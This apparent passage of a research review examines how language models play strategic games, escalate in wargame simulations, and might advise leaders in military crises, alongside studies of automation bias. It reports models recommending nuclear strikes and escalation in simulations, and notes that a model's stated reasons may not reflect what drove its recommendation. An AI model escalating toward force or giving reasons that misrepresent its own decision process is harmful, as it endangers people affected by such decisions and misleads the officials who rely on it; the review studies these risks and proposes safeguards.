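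People don't play this way. In the original experiment, by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top when the prize was this large. Foster's models chose Top between 95 and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering. Foster read a sample of the replies from versions with larger prizes. In every sampled reply from the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma reasoned that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, wrote "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

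These models were given the textbook solution and still made the human choice, the opposite of what Teo's equations predict. Top can be the right choice in a single game, since its expected payoff is higher if Column chooses Left more than one time in eight. But a player who always chooses Top is easy to exploit.

Part of the problem is that models are bad at randomizing, even without an opponent. When Foster asked them to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter the rest of the time, models that reasoned first almost always picked the likelier letter. With a random number generator, their choices came within about 3 percentage points of the requested probabilities. In the game, though, they had to decide whether to use it. Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always did and came close to equilibrium, while Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when Row's prize was larger. Even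 with the generator available, four of the six models were predictable enough that an opponent who knew their habits could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium.

Foster also found that when all of Row's prizes for matching were equal, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Because Foster had listed each action first equally often, the models chose Top half the time overall, exactly as the equilibrium requires. A researcher who looked only at that average would have mistaken this for perfect equilibrium play.

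A model may also fail to act on its own forecast, as GPT-4 did in Battle of the Sexes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that this problem has shrunk in the simplest games but returns in slightly larger ones. Best-responding to the model's own stated beliefs would have increased expected earnings in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of those with three.

### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

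Elbaum and Panter tested two changes that an ordinary user could make, one of them to the prompt. Of the prompt changes, the request to write about de-escalation lowered the average escalation score the most. A more neutral request, to balance the nation's objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, lowered it by 28%, about half as much.

The other change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero reduced it by 48%. Some of the escalation at the original temperature therefore came from the model sampling less likely words. Lowering the temperature would instead increase escalation in a model whose most likely answer was a nuclear strike, because it would then recommend one nearly every time. Some commercial models don't let users change the temperature.

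Both changes made the crisis milder, but it still grew. On the last of the 14 days, the average score was 11.1 with the original settings, 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, chosen as a hard test because it had little safety training, and ran each condition only ten times. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion.

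They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A lower score could mean good judgement or yielding too much. In the George Mason game, GPT-4's restraint encouraged the China team to seize two groups of islands. Changing the rules can help both sides. Cobben and colleagues report that additions such as a mediator improved collective outcomes by up to 31%.

### Tested causes and conjectures

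The experiments provide much better evidence about what changes a model's choice than about where the tendency came from. Good evidence shows that labels, stories, languages and country names can change a choice even when the payoffs stay the same. This makes it unlikely that models in general apply formal theory literally, since under the theory it doesn't matter whether an action is called "Defect" or "Square". The evidence that instructions reduce escalation is also experimental, but it comes from one small model.

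Recall is consistent with Llama 8B's play in the prisoner's dilemma and with the repeated invasions of Russia, but much of the evidence conflicts with it as a general explanation of how models differ from people. Goals clearly affect some models, but the claim that goals, rather than the models themselves, cause escalation is still a hypothesis. The claim that strategic literature causes escalation is a conjecture, because nobody has changed the literature a model learns from and then measured how it plays.

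The last two claims could both be true. An instruction to win can only bring out behaviour that a model has already learned, and a model trained on many accounts of nuclear threats may not make such threats until it is given a goal that seems to require them. An experiment to detect this would have to vary both the goal and the training text, for example by training one copy of a model on many more accounts of crises that ended in compromise.

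## Models as advisers to decision-makers

In most of the experiments so far, a model's choice took effect at once, whereas advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. The harm that a model can do as an adviser by applying game theory literally therefore depends on what people ask it for and how readily they follow the answer.

### One attack and three kinds of advice

Suppose a rival fires missiles at a radar station on a disputed island and kills twelve soldiers. The president can respond with protests and sanctions, strike the launch site without notice, or announce the strike an hour ahead so that the crews can leave. Announcing it lowers the risk of a wider war but impresses the rival less. The values assigned to the outcomes are invented, and a wider war counts as −45.

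| Reply | Value if the rival stops there | Chance of a wider war | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | −2 | 0% | −2 |
| Announced strike | 1 | 5% | −1.3 |
| Unannounced strike | 5 | 25% | −7.5 |

The announced strike is the least bad choice, but a model could steer the president away from it in any of three roles.

If the president asks only for a forecast, the model might reason that no rational rival would widen a war it expects to lose, and put the chance of that at 2%. The unannounced strike would then seem worth 4. If the president asks for options, the model might omit the announced strike. Even with perfect forecasts, the president would then choose no force, and could not tell from the memo that a better option was missing. If the president asks for a recommendation, the model might forecast correctly and list every option but misjudge the stakes. A model told to restore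 deterrence might value a wider war at only −10, which would make the unannounced strike worth 1.25 and the announced one 0.45.

Each meaning of "literal" could cause a different error in each role.

| Habit | Forecasting the rival | Proposing options | Recommending a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | Reports one equilibrium, in which the rival backs down, as the forecast | Drops any reply that is not part of an equilibrium | Picks the equilibrium reply even when the forecast favours another |
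| Rational-opponent assumption | Puts the chance of a wider war near zero | Omits a hotline call because the rival should already understand | Has no plan for a rival that misreads the strike |
| Textbook strategy | Predicts that firmness will deter | Fills the list with threats and shows of resolve | Advises a public vow to strike again without asking whether the rival has made one too |
| Taking the stated game as complete | Ignores pressures on the rival that the briefing omits, such as a possible coup | Uses only the tools in the briefing | Counts deterrence and territory but not the dead |

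Some of these errors are better documented than others. GPT-5.2's nuclear strike over mineral rights is a clear case of a choice based only on the stated prize. Errors in forecasting are less predictable, because models have overestimated both how forgiving and how calculating people are. Few experiments have examined the options that models propose when they aren't given a list to choose from.

The president is also more likely to catch some errors than others. A foolish option on a list is easy to reject, but a bad forecast may look reasonable until the rival acts, and a one-sentence recommendation can hide errors of all three kinds.

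### What governments use models for

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. In a hostile opinion column, *Perilous Surrender*, Kampmark (2026) calls this "cognitive surrender". But the number of people with access doesn't show what they ask the models, and most of a defence department's work is administrative.

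Diplomats use AI for routine work too. According to the Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), which urges the State Department to do more with AI, the technology drafts speeches, sorts consular emails, analyses videos of UN Security Council debates and detects early signs of conflict. It can also simulate negotiations. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that the Defense and State departments were experimenting with their own AI systems, and that Britain was exploring using AI to plan negotiation scenarios. Benjamin Jensen, one of the researchers behind the nuclear benchmark, said at the time that the use of AI in foreign policy decisions was still at an early stage.

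Some military uses are much closer to the fighting. The Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American forces used it extensively in the war against Iran, where it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Choosing targets quickly is a different task from advising a president on whether to fight.

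None of these uses shows that a leader has asked a language model whether to respond to an attack. But routine work can affect such a decision. For example, a model that summarises overnight cables could leave out a warning the minister needed to see.

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the security analyst P. W. Singer cites two commitments that are more specific: a US law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

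These commitments govern who decides, but they allow a model to advise. A president who read a model's recommendation for two minutes and then approved it would arguably have kept all of them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means or how to hold each other to it.

### Whether people follow the advice

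People can rely on a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, or distrust it without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses accidents involving cars, airliners and air defence systems to argue that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Distrust can be just as deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner and shot it down.

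Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple version of the same problem. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

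Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it. The evidence about experts is thin, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

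In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, civilians switched to a wrong answer after about 18% of the AI's incorrect recommendations, and cadets after about 8%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and accuracy in practice rounds.

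Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI protected the cadets, but they can't establish this. AI background, as they measured it, had no clear effect on who followed bad advice, so the cadets' knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier. In practice rounds, the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the cadets 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to defer to almost any adviser, although adjusting for practice accuracy should have removed some of this effect.

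The cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Both groups kept their first answer after a correct recommendation in about 45% of all the rounds analysed. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, but the number of rounds implies that they included cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants had no reason to change their answer in those cases, so the figure is a poor measure of distrust.

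Cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when it was labeled as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was labeled as still being tested. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but the researchers had assigned these labels at random, so an adviser labeled as tested was no more likely to be right. Training officers to trust tested systems will protect them only if the testing was good.

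These cadets were about 23 on average and had no career experience, so the experiment tested education rather than experience. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study of serving personnel, found too little trust in AI rather than too much. In two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system, 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that the difference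 disappeared when they received more detailed information.

Distrust led to restraint in those experiments because the system was recommending strikes. If a model advised patience and the generals advised an attack, the same distrust could make an attack more likely.

A project at the Australian Army Research Centre used realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may not always give an AI tool's data any weight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) covers more senior people and a more relevant kind of decision. It reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic-level decisions. The survey recorded what officers say they would trust, so it cannot show whether they would notice bad advice in a crisis.

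The aircraft and targeting experiments differ from strategic advice in ways that make it hard to say whether officials would rely on a language model more or less. Participants could often check an aircraft's correct identity against a guide, but officials cannot look up whether a rival will back down. Participants in the aircraft task also recorded their own judgement before they saw the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. This would not apply to an official who asks a model for its view at the start of a crisis, before forming their own.

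A language model also gives reasons for its recommendations, and the Israeli experiments suggest that explanations reduce distrust and encourage people to evaluate a recommendation more thoughtfully. But the reasons a model writes may not be what caused its recommendation, so an official could come to trust it because of them without having anything reliable to check. A good record may also cause problems. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Officials who have received many good summaries from a model may therefore give little scrutiny to its advice about war.

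### Human blind spots

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) argues that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying weaknesses in human judgement. This could happen even if the AI's information is accurate. In one example, a system correctly detects that a rival's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as possible preparation for an attack.

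Slovic and Lin's main evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and 27.6% in a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

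The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using nuclear weapons at all rose to 40%, because the strike that killed 100,000 now looked moderate. A model could have the same effect on the president in the island crisis without saying anything false. If it added an attack on the rival's capital to the list of options for completeness, the unannounced strike on the launch site might look like a compromise.

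The experiments involved members of the public and no AI, so they show a human weakness but not that models make it worse. They can even support the use of models. If every death counts equally, a strike that kills 2 million is far worse than one that kills 100,000, and a model that applied this rule literally would have corrected the respondents' judgement. But it can do so only if the calculation includes deaths, and the prompt in Touchent's experiment never mentioned civilians.

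### Human misuse

Singer thinks fear of AI starting a nuclear war distracts from more realistic dangers. He argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a machine the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice when they disagree. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share this power. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

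Singer expects AI to make war more likely in other ways. It fuels an arms race, and it makes military strength harder to judge, because a government can count a rival's missiles but can't measure the quality of its AI in the same way. It also guides manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. By contrast, officials in the Cuban missile crisis had time to reject many of the most dangerous American proposals, which came up in the first few days.

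His argument is convincing about handing over the decision but weaker about advice. A model's advice can matter even if a leader neither consults it personally nor follows it blindly. A junior official could use one to draft the options, and the president might never learn where they came from. Kimball worries about this kind of influence, in which commanders under pressure receive machine-generated options that neglect more creative solutions. A leader's self-confidence is not much protection either, because they may welcome a model's support for a plan they already favour.

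The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the views of more than 60 people from government, industry and research at a February 2026 roundtable. They regarded AI in nuclear research and development as less risky than AI in decision support, where they thought the risks could be extreme. One panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people is slow. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement of risk, but it identifies a drawback of fast advice that a test of accuracy would miss.

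### The case for using models

Elbaum and Panter argue that models can generate ideas without human bias or emotion, but accept that interpreting an adversary's intentions or signalling resolve requires human insight and empathy. Their claim about bias and emotion is less well supported than their claim about the need for human insight. Models may have no emotions to cloud their judgement, but they have repeatedly shown biases about countries and labels, many of which they probably learned from people.

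According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI in wargames should be judged against human play, not perfection. This is fair, since the RAND and MIT games showed that experienced people also misjudge opponents and overlook practical limits. But that standard would support using a model only if someone compared the decisions officials make with and without the model.

In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. All four passed without receiving the core course materials. The examiners could ask follow-up questions, so memorised answers alone would probably not have been enough. But a model that follows textbook strategy could also do very well in such an examination, and the result might lead officers to trust the model more than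 they should in a crisis.

The evidence is most favourable to using models to challenge an existing plan. In the wargame that Wolfe describes, NATO attachés recognised much of what a model playing Russia did, despite its factual mistakes. A president's staff could ask a model for five ways the rival might answer the announced strike. The exercise would be worthwhile even if four were absurd, as long as the fifth was new, although a forecast with that record would be useless.

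Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can ever play as people do. Human players forget things, bear grudges and care about survival, and Cohen argues that these traits help a game resemble a real conflict. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated rival's moves as a forecast, but it matters less when the model only suggests possibilities for people to judge.

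Generating more options can also be dangerous. Shereshevsky imagines an intelligence staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armed forces don't have to attack every lawful target, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. He and Yuval Shany argue that removing this limit could greatly increase destruction even if every strike were lawful. They offer this as theory, not as a finding. Their argument suggests that more options don't always improve a decision, particularly if nearly all of them involve force.

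### Safeguards

Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three models gives bad advice 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in 10.4% of cases, but if they always make the same errors, the figure remains 20%.

Models share some errors. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that some of the eight older models it tested were much more inclined to escalate than others, but all eight recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. In the later nuclear benchmark, seven of its eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Nearly every pair of models in that benchmark differed significantly on escalation, but no pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. Consulting a second model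 is therefore more useful for revealing doubt about an escalation than for confirming a view of a country that both models share.

Running a model repeatedly can expose an unstable recommendation, but not an error the model makes consistently. If nine out of ten runs recommend the unannounced strike, that shows only that the model is consistent. The War on the Rocks article compares the error to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which repeated weighing will not correct.

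Stating the assumptions about the rival is more promising, because people can argue with them. In the island crisis, the unannounced strike is better than the announced one only if it has less than about a 13% chance of causing a wider war. A president who read this in a memo would know which number to question, and an intelligence officer who knew the rival's leader could explain why an estimate of 2% was too low. The stated assumptions might still have no effect on the recommendation. The staff could test this by changing the chance to 30% and asking the model again. If it still recommended the unannounced strike, they could not trust its stated reasoning.

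A small model escalated less when asked to consider de-escalation, which gives some experimental support for requiring a case for restraint. But restraint can also backfire, as GPT-4's did in the Taiwan game that Jaffer and Jones describe. It would be safer to require the strongest case against whatever the model recommends and always include a peaceful option. In the experiments with two nuclear strikes, comparing the strikes made one of them look acceptable, which suggests that the president should see the costs and benefits of not striking beside those of each attack.

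A simpler precaution is for officials to write down their own judgement before they read the model's. Participants in the aircraft task did this, and many ignored bad advice. Because everyone did it, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Several organisations want outside checks on how governments use these systems. Kimball calls for regular reports from military officials and independent audits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its safeguards with AI in mind. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a testing programme that would include how well people and AI perform together. This is the most relevant proposal because a capable officer can still work poorly with a capable model.

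An audit could confirm that staff repeated a question, recorded the assumptions and considered a peaceful option, but not that the forecast about the rival was right. A wargame would test these safeguards better. Some teams of experienced officials would receive a model's advice and others would not. The organisers would make some of the advice deliberately bad, give the safeguards to only some of the advised teams, and see which teams noticed the bad advice.
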